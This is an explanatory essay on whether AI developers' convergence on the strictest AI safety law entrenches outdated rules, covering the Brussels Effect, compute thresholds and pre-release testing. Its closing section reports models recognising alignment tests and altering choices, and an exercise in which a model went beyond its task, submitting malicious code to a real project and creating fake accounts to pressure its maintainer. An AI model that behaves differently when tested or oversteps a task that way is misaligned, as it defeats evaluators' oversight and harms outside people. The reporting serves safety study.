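# Does following the strictest AI rule worldwide lock in outdated safety requirements?

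## What it means for a rule to be adopted worldwide, to become outdated and to be entrenched

Governments regulate products within their own borders, but many companies sell in dozens of countries. These companies can make a separate version for each market, or they can build one version to the strictest rules they face and sell it everywhere, which often costs less than running several production lines. A company's global baseline is the single set of requirements it applies in all its markets. Scholars of regulation have studied how companies adopt the strictest rules worldwide since the 1990s, mostly in cars, chemicals, food and data protection.

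Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for the developers of the most capable AI models. The largest developers do business in all four places, so the old question of whether companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere, familiar from cars and chemicals, now applies to them. AI capabilities change within months, but legislation usually takes years. If the developers all build to one strict rule and other governments copy it, a requirement that made sense in 2025 might stay in force across the world long after changes in the technology have made it outdated.

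Parts of this argument are already in print. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law, describes a dilemma in which acting on AI too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies" but waiting leaves society exposed. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) warns of "regulatory monocultures", in which many countries' laws rest on the same concepts, so one change in technology can disrupt them all. Neither makes the stronger claim that a rule becomes harder to revise because others have adopted it.

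### The California effect and the Brussels Effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" for the way strict standards in one large, rich jurisdiction spread to others. In a National Public Radio interview (Ma and Woods, 2022), he gave car emissions as the prime example. Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles in 1967, but California's delegation won an exception, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

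*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) describes how one government's standard can spread to other countries. A government can bar products that don't meet its standards from its market. An exporter who wants to sell there redesigns the product, and then finds it cheaper to make the new design for every market than to keep making the old one as well. The exporter then also has a reason to ask its home government for the same standard, since rivals who sell only at home would have to redesign their products too.

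The statistical evidence is patchier than the theory. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export more cars and car parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, but they describe earlier results as mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of pollution controls in US states between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two findings are compatible because much spending on pollution control goes into factories, which are not exported as cars are.

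In *The Brussels Effect*, Anu Bradford (2012), a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the European Union. She argues that the EU can set rules for global business without treaties or threats, because companies adopt its rules for their own commercial reasons. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a later version of the article, gives five conditions that must all hold for this to happen.

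1. The regulator governs a large market, so that companies would rather comply than leave. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little effect on US manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. EU car rules did reach Korean and Japanese manufacturers, who sold many.
2. It has regulatory capacity: the expertise to write rules, and the power to fine companies or shut them out.
3. It prefers strict rules. Where another jurisdiction is stricter, that one sets the standard, as the United States did for corporate governance after the Enron scandal.
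4. It regulates targets that cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules on food safety, whereas a company can move its money or its place of incorporation.
5. The product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot sensibly split it by market.

Bradford puts most weight on the fifth condition. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. Most often it is cost. Bradford (2021) added reputation in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, since some firms do not want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection. Other products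 and practices are easy to split. Film distributors gave DVDs different codes for different regions, and an employer can pay a different minimum wage in each country. The obstacle can also disappear, because a company that finds uniformity expensive has a reason to find a way to divide its product.

Bradford sets aside whether strict standards are efficient or desirable. Her five conditions explain how a rule spreads, and they would apply equally to a rule that was no longer useful.

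### Adoption by companies and copying by governments

Bradford distinguishes two ways an EU rule can spread. In the *de facto* Brussels Effect, companies follow the rule worldwide although only the EU requires it. In the *de jure* Brussels Effect, other governments write a similar rule into their own law. They may do so because exporters who already comply have lobbied for it, or because adapting a detailed text that is already available in several languages saves a small ministry a lot of drafting. According to Bradford, the de facto effect is more common and often occurs without the de jure one.

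California's car standards are an example, within one country, of governments copying another government's rule. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards* lists 13 other states and Washington, D.C., that have written those standards into their own law.

The distinction matters when the original rule is revised. A company can drop a practice as soon as no law in its markets requires it, but a government that has copied the rule has to amend its own statute, which it will do on its own timetable and may never do.

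### The AI laws, and why no single one is the strictest

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many kinds of AI. Its most demanding requirements for general-purpose models apply to "systemic-risk" models, broadly those whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

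The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that describes how a developer can meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

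New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires faster incident reporting. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must also register with the state by that date, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is modelled on the California and New York laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It goes beyond both by requiring developers to submit to an independent audit every year, a difference that *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) highlights.

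Similarities among these laws are weak evidence of a Brussels Effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces much of what the laws share to a 2023 US executive order and to experts who worked on several of the texts at once. This comparison and Kodama and Chen's show how the four sets of rules differ on two points.

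| Rules | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional, but developers disclose whether they use one |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional, but developers disclose whether they use one |
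| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Independent audit every year |

Suppose a developer wants one internal procedure that satisfies all four. For an imminent danger to life, it needs the American states' 24-hour deadline. For a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it needs the Code's two-day deadline, which is shorter than New York's 72 hours. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it needs New York's 72 hours rather than the Code's five days, provided the event meets New York's definition of an incident. It also needs Illinois's audit, the EU's lower compute threshold and the Code's list of risks, which is longer because it includes large-scale manipulation, a risk the state laws do not cover.

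Bradford anticipated that when countries are strict on different points and a company cannot treat its markets separately, the company may end up with a baseline stricter than any single regulator required. The leading regulator can also change. Vogel finds in *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard* that American health, safety and environmental rules were typically the world's strictest from 1960 to 1990, and that the EU has since become stricter than the US on many important standards. "The strictest rule" is therefore a combination of rules from different jurisdictions, and no one legislature controls all of it.

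### Three ways a requirement becomes outdated

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes AI as a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A requirement is outdated when changes in the technology have made it useless, too weak, or an obstacle to a better method.

A requirement is useless when following it takes effort but no longer reduces any risk. CSIS describes a possible case in which models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP run for months without serious incident while the dangerous frontier moves to 10²⁷ FLOP. Paperwork on the 10²⁶ models would then no longer make anyone safer.

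A requirement that is too weak fails to cover the danger it was written to address. An early version of the RAISE Act covered certain cheap models only if their developers had made them by distillation, a technique that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS points out that models made small and powerful by any other technique would have fallen outside the rule. New York's legislators removed the reference to distillation before the bill became law.

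An obstructive requirement delays or blocks something better. Vogel (2015) describes the best-known example, from medicine, in *Regulatory Excellence*. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress gave the United States the world's strictest rules for approving drugs. Average development times rose from 8.1 years in the 1960s to 14.2 in the 1980s, and thirteen of the fourteen significant new drugs that government auditors tracked reached European patients first. Those rules were demanding from the day they passed, so the case illustrates obstruction better than ageing, but in both situations people go without an improvement because the required process is slow.

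How much freedom a company has under an outdated rule depends on whether the rule is too weak, useless or obstructive. Most safety rules set a minimum, so a developer who thinks a rule is too weak can immediately do more than it requires in every market, without asking permission. A developer who thinks a rule is useless must keep complying for as long as it is law anywhere the developer wants to sell. When a rule obstructs a new method, a company can sometimes run the old and new methods side by side and pay for both, but sometimes using the old method makes the new one impossible.

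So the fear of lock-in applies most directly to useless and obstructive requirements. Weak requirements do harm differently, because companies that do only the minimum put pressure on competitors that do more, and because the public may believe the problem is solved. Governor Gavin Newsom raised the second concern when he vetoed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security".

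### What counts as entrenchment

In the argument about global baselines, a rule is entrenched if its adoption by others makes it harder to revise than the ordinary slowness of lawmaking already does. Other writers use the word more broadly. Bradford writes of EU rules that "become entrenched" in foreign legal systems, meaning that they take hold there. Singer and colleagues mean that a policy, once passed, is hard to dislodge.

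Rules can be very slow to change without being entrenched. In 1974 two American scientists published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, might be destroying the ozone layer. By Vogel's account, US agencies banned nonessential uses in 1978. European officials wanted stronger proof, concluded as late as 1983 that they needed no further rules, and changed course only after a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted the gases worldwide, followed in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. Vogel attributes Europe's delay to a high standard of proof and a calm public. Other countries' copying of a weak rule played no part in it.

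To isolate entrenchment, one would measure the time *T* between the moment a requirement becomes outdated and the moment the legislature revises it:

*entrenchment = T (with adoption elsewhere) − T (the same rule without it)*

Nobody can observe how quickly a rule that has spread abroad would have been revised if it had not spread, so the evidence has to come from approximations. The most useful is to compare two requirements from the same legislature, similar in age and complexity, only one of which has spread. Another is to search the record of a single revision for delays that exist only because of outside adopters, such as an objection from a foreign government or a plea from companies that had already paid to comply. Both methods can mislead, because rules that spread tend to concern large industries with organised interests, and such rules would be slow to change anyway. Spreading could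 also speed up revision, since a rule with many users has many people finding fault with it.

American drug approval shows how several causes can entrench a rule at once. In 1985 approval took more than thirty months in the United States and six in Britain or France, and years of criticism had barely changed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Vogel gives three reasons. The agency saw its mission as keeping unsafe drugs out, its officials stood to lose a lot from a bad approval and gain nothing from a good one, and other countries had treated it as the "gold standard" for so long that it took little interest in what they did differently. Only the third reason involves adoption abroad, and the first two would have slowed the FDA even if no other country had imitated it.

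### The four premises

The claim that a global baseline locks in outdated AI safety requirements is true only if four premises are all true.

1. Companies converge on the strictest rule. AI developers build to the most demanding requirements they face and apply them even where no law obliges them to. Evidence that developers routinely keep separate versions for different markets, or hold products back from strict ones, would refute this. So would evidence that their common practices came first and the laws merely wrote them down.
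2. The rule goes out of date. As AI capabilities change, some requirements in the baseline become useless, too weak or obstructive. The premise would be false if legislators had written the duties so generally that their content moves with the technology, as a duty to keep one's own safety plan current might.
3. Convergence slows revision. An outdated requirement lasts longer because other companies and governments have adopted it. If legislatures revise widely adopted rules as quickly as comparable domestic ones, or more quickly, there is no entrenchment, however long the revision takes.
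4. The result is worse than the alternatives. The harm from slow revision exceeds the harm from what would realistically replace a common baseline, such as conflicting national rules, weaker rules or none. The premise fails if those alternatives cost more, or if the delay mostly stops governments from discarding protections that are still needed.

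## Whether AI companies follow the strictest rule everywhere

In August 2022, almost two years before the EU passed its AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tried to forecast which of the Act's duties companies would apply outside Europe. The forecast was based on the European Commission's first draft, which dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, such as AI for medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and EU negotiators were still arguing about whether to add some.

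Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply requirements worldwide when the costs are mostly one-off. A company that has documented a system's purpose, accuracy and likely failures for European customers can give the same document to American customers at almost no extra cost. A new risk-management process can likewise be used elsewhere at little extra cost. One study for the Commission estimated that a quality-management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, which is very little for a large developer. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread where they led to changes in the underlying model.

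They were less sure that companies would apply duties worldwide if the cost grows with the number of users. Human oversight may need extra staff in every market, much as content moderation does, and Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators by one 2021 estimate. They expected EU rules to have little effect elsewhere on credit scoring, where national or regional companies dominate, or on most government uses of AI. Bans would also have little effect outside the EU, because a company can comply by not offering the banned product in Europe.

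The duty to use good training data could make companies either more or less likely to follow EU rules worldwide. A company that has paid for a more representative dataset has little reason to keep using the old one elsewhere. But the draft also required developers to consider the geographical setting in which people would use the system. If regulators took that to mean training on European data, companies would have to build a separate European model, and would then have less reason to follow EU rules anywhere else.

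### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung use the word "fork" for the point in development at which one product becomes two. A late fork costs a company little. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, for example, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe but not elsewhere. A company can just as easily tell only users in Europe that they are talking to a chatbot, by checking where each visitor's internet address is.

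A developer that splits its product into separate versions early in development has to collect different data or train a different model, and then maintain both versions. This is expensive because AI developers spend heavily on building a model and comparatively little on serving each extra customer. In 2022 it was unclear how many legal requirements a developer could meet after building a model, by filtering its answers or fine-tuning it (training it a little further on selected examples).

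Some duties on today's most capable models affect the product everywhere, because making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If the EU requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and people everywhere use that same model, the developer has also tested the American product. A filter that blocks certain answers is different, because the developer can switch it on for European users alone.

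### The choice between one version and two

An example with invented numbers shows how a company might decide. Suppose an EU duty has become useless, and complying with it costs the company €2 million for each release outside the EU. The company could avoid that cost by keeping a separate non-EU version, which would cost €20 million a year.

| Releases per year | Yearly cost of following the duty outside the EU | Yearly cost of a separate version | Cheaper choice |
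|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €12 million | €20 million | One version |
| 10 | €20 million | €20 million | No difference |
| 12 | €24 million | €20 million | Two versions |

In general, a company splits its product when *n* × *c* > *F*, where *n* is the number of releases per year, *c* the cost of the duty per release and *F* the yearly cost of a second version. A company that does this never spends more than *F* per year on useless duties outside the EU. So if a rule becomes costly enough, companies stop following it outside the EU, which limits how far their habits can entrench it.

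That limit depends on how much it costs to maintain a separate version without the duty. If the company could drop the duty by changing a setting, at a cost of €1 million a year, it would make a separate version from the first release. If it had to train a second model for €200 million a year, it would keep following the useless duty everywhere until it reached 100 releases a year. A requirement that affects training can therefore waste a lot of money worldwide before any company abandons it where it isn't required.

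Companies also weigh the combined cost of all the duties when deciding whether to sell a separate version. Suppose a second useless duty costs €1.5 million per release. At six releases a year, neither duty alone would justify a separate version, but together they cost €21 million a year, so the company makes a separate EU version and drops both duties elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung make the related point that companies already selling different versions have less reason to apply the next European rule everywhere.

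This limit works only for costs that the company bears. A rule that has become too weak costs the company nothing, so the company has no reason to treat markets differently. If a rule blocks a better safety method, part of the harm falls on the public, and the company may ignore that part when it decides.

### What the developers have signed

Most of Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast remains untested. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that the EU might add duties for general-purpose models, and it did. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU, though they mentioned California as another possible source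 of rules that spread. Congress has not passed stricter legislation, but Illinois now goes further than the EU on annual audits.

The best evidence on general-purpose models is which companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The list includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer.

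Signing is weak evidence that a company follows the Code worldwide. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in Europe. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company could have signed for the benefits or because of pressure while planning to do less elsewhere. xAI's choice also shows that companies can accept European rules on one subject and resist them on another.

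Companies' later use of the Code is more informative. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, a single document that explains how its practices meet both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. That fits the prediction that companies would run one risk-management process for all markets. But OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and writes that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company has strengthened its safety, security and transparency work "in line with the EU framework". If so, European law probably changed some of OpenAI's practices, though the company would have had to make some of those changes for its European users anyway.

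### Where each law is strictest

Companies can only follow the strictest rule where the rules differ, and the basic requirements are nearly the same. The Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to assess and reduce risks, and to write a safety framework and publish at least a version of it. A developer that does these things everywhere may just be obeying several similar laws. CSIS's comparison shows larger differences in scope.

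| Point of difference | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10²⁵ FLOP and above, plus smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | EU |
| Scale of harm | Includes serious harm to one person, to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | EU |
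| Risks to society, such as mass manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | EU |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Under a separate EU directive | Detailed, with yearly written notices to staff | None in the final text | EU and California |

The EU is strictest on most questions of scope, while the American states have some of the shortest deadlines and, in Illinois, the strictest audit requirement. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The second group is a good test of whether companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, because the EU's heaviest duties apply to those models and the fuller duties in California and New York do not. If developers take the same precautions with these models for American users as for European ones, they are going beyond what American law requires. Nobody has published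 a systematic comparison of the precautions taken for the two groups of users.

The American laws also leave out several strict requirements that legislators considered. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill that CSIS examined includes this requirement. Legislators in California and New York each included mandatory outside evaluation in a draft, then removed it. According to CSIS, the states passed the modest proposals that resembled what the industry was already doing.

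At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to write safety frameworks, more than a year before the EU published its Code. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who found that published company frameworks already matched much of the Code. Developers therefore had a common approach to the basic duties before the laws took effect, so the strictest law contributed less to the shared baseline than the first premise implies. The premise is more plausible for details that came from legislators, such as the Code's longer list of risks.

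Companies can also act differently under the same text. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with biological or cyber attacks.

### Citing the AI Act and following it

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cite the AI Act, 47% are headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington* that the foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels Effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based".

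The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies have any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cite the Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is roughly 3% of the whole sample. Of those 96, about 34 (35%) are American, and nearly 40% are information technology companies.

A company that cites the Act may not follow it, or may follow it only in Europe. Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation under the Act, but also that it binds any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 probably sell there, so their citations may describe ordinary legal compliance. That would count as a de facto Brussels Effect only if they did the same for customers elsewhere, such as in Brazil or Japan. The disclosures also show little of what happens in practice. Only 12.4% of all the companies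 have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it.

The non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on some basics, such as board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have influenced them, or well-run companies with large legal departments may be more likely to cite it.

### Products that Europe gets late or never

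Instead of offering one version worldwide or a separate version for a market with a strict law, a company can keep its product out of that market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US launch, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

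The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text products. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the primary cause (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between 11% and 7% probably reflects how they apply them. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law means for language models.

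Some well-known AI products reached Europe late. Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and was soon extending them to more than 100 countries, while Europeans still saw ordinary links, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Companies said they were being prudent, but many European policymakers suspected them of delaying to make a political point, CEPA reported. Companies can sort customers by location cheaply, but not perfectly. By early 2025, guides were circulating that showed Europeans how to disguise their location and use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, Fortune (2025) reported.

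These cases count against the first premise, because a company that withholds a product from Europe still sells it elsewhere without following the European rule. But they are a minority and have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. Even the 71-day wait for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, applied only to the web app, and European developers could build on the model from the first day. However, releasing a model on the same date does not prove that Europeans and Americans received the same product with the same safeguards.

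The GovAI figures work out to about twelve releases per company per year, so a duty that costs money at every release, like the one in the invented example, quickly becomes expensive. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of their data and were not yet enforceable.

### The dispute over an AI Brussels Effect

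Alex Engler made the sceptical case in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He argued that a manufacturer with a single assembly line saves money by making one product, but that software is far easier to vary. He expected the effect to be strong for LinkedIn, which recommends job candidates using data from a worldwide network of users, because its owner, Microsoft, could hardly separate a European part. But a developer that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes many models for different jobs and regions, and Engler expected it to follow the Act for the European ones. Outside the EU, it might still keep automatic logs, which are cheap once someone has written the code, but it would probably skip expensive human oversight.

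Siegmann and Anderljung, in their 2022 forecast, agreed with Engler on much of this but differed on chatbot notices. Engler expected most websites to adopt the notices worldwide because the change is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this merely plausible, since such a small change is also easy to limit to Europe. They expected it to depend on whether customers elsewhere came to see a missing notice as dishonest. A 2018 California law requires some chatbot notices, but when they wrote, nobody had published a study of whether these had spread beyond the state.

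The most capable general-purpose models look more like LinkedIn than like custom hiring software under Engler's test, because one trained model serves users in many countries. His scepticism is therefore least convincing for the systems that AI safety laws address, and more convincing for the layers around the model, such as filters, notices and product features.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, which the researchers interpret as a lasting Brussels Effect. They found only faint traces of the AI Act. Mistral, an EU company, was the only developer to mention it explicitly, in a supplementary document. The researchers quote a legal commentary that calls the Act's expected global influence a "Brussels Mirage". Their finding is only a modest reason to doubt that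 the Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy policies are unlikely to describe tests for dangerous capabilities, and the study appeared only a few months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

Engler also objects that the EU doesn't write the rules alone. The AI Act leaves many technical details for products to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments take part in both. If manufacturers everywhere adopt the resulting standards, the EU will have required rules but shared the decision about what they contain. Similarly, some of the same experts worked on several of the AI safety texts. CSIS names Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, who supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on technical risks. Many of the same companies also commented on all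 the texts.

Almost all of this evidence predates August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers could make companies more or less likely to use one version worldwide. A developer that risks a heavy fine for giving a European the wrong version has a reason to keep only one. But if the Commission's demands become expensive to meet, it has more to gain from making a separate version or leaving Europe out of a launch.

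## How AI safety requirements become outdated

The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 are recent, but parts of both already fit the technology less well than they did. Legislators assumed that the computing power used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it is. They also relied on tests before release, which are informative only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it will in use. And the EU built its law around products, which normally can't hurt people outside the company until they go on sale.

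### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers want the heaviest duties to fall on the most capable models, but capability is hard to write into a statute. The European Commission, in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), considered it unfeasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and used training compute instead. Compute combines two things that tend to make a model more capable, its size and the amount of data it learns from. A common rule of thumb is:

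*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and has two weeks to notify the Commission if it expects to cross the threshold.

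The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. These changes can make the threshold too high for some models and too low for others at the same time. Suppose, as a hypothetical rate, that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would have an equally capable successor at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027, which would fall below the threshold and avoid the extra duties. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold with models that are well behind the best. The extra duties may be useless for those models.

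Compute thresholds can also miss changes in what an existing model can do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm note from Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly changed what an openly available model could do by fine-tuning it on fairly little data, using far less than a third of the original training compute.

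The threshold also excludes the compute that a model uses after training, while it works on an answer. A developer can let a model work on one problem for hours, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. With enough extra compute, a model below the threshold might outperform one above it. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers to take account of the computing resources available when a model is in use, and suggests increases in those resources as one possible trigger for new tests. But only developers of systemic-risk models have these duties, and the threshold normally identifies those models by training compute alone.

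The EU has some protection against this because its threshold creates a presumption that both officials and developers can challenge. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The legal test behind the threshold also changes with the technology, since the Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as whatever the leading models can do at the time. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act.

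Designation has a practical weakness: a developer whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model itself, perhaps only after release. The CSIS comparison lists no power for California to designate smaller models, so a very capable model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside the state's definition however dangerous it was.

### Tests that models recognise

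Developers that follow the Code must complete a full risk assessment, including tests of the model, at least before they release it in the EU. These tests are useful only if the model behaves similarly after release. Car emissions regulators have had trouble with laboratory tests that did not match driving on the road. AI models can also work out that they are being tested, which complicates the problem.

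The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it reliably acts as intended.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure how often the suspicion mattered. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the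 direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how far to discount a good result.

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator is 80% confident that a model is safe before testing it. A safe model always passes, while an unsafe model behaves safely and passes whenever it recognises a test, but fails 80% of the time when it doesn't. If an unsafe model recognises a share *r* of tests, it passes with probability *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*), and Bayes' rule gives the regulator's confidence after a pass.

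| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes | Regulator's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 87.0% |
| 96% | 96.8% | 80.5% |

In the last row, the regulator has learned almost nothing. This is a worst case, because real models don't always behave perfectly when they suspect a test. The 96% in AISI's trial counts only suspicion, which doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour. A failed test is informative in every row, because only an unsafe model can fail.

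Test recognition can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI ran an exercise in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

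Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

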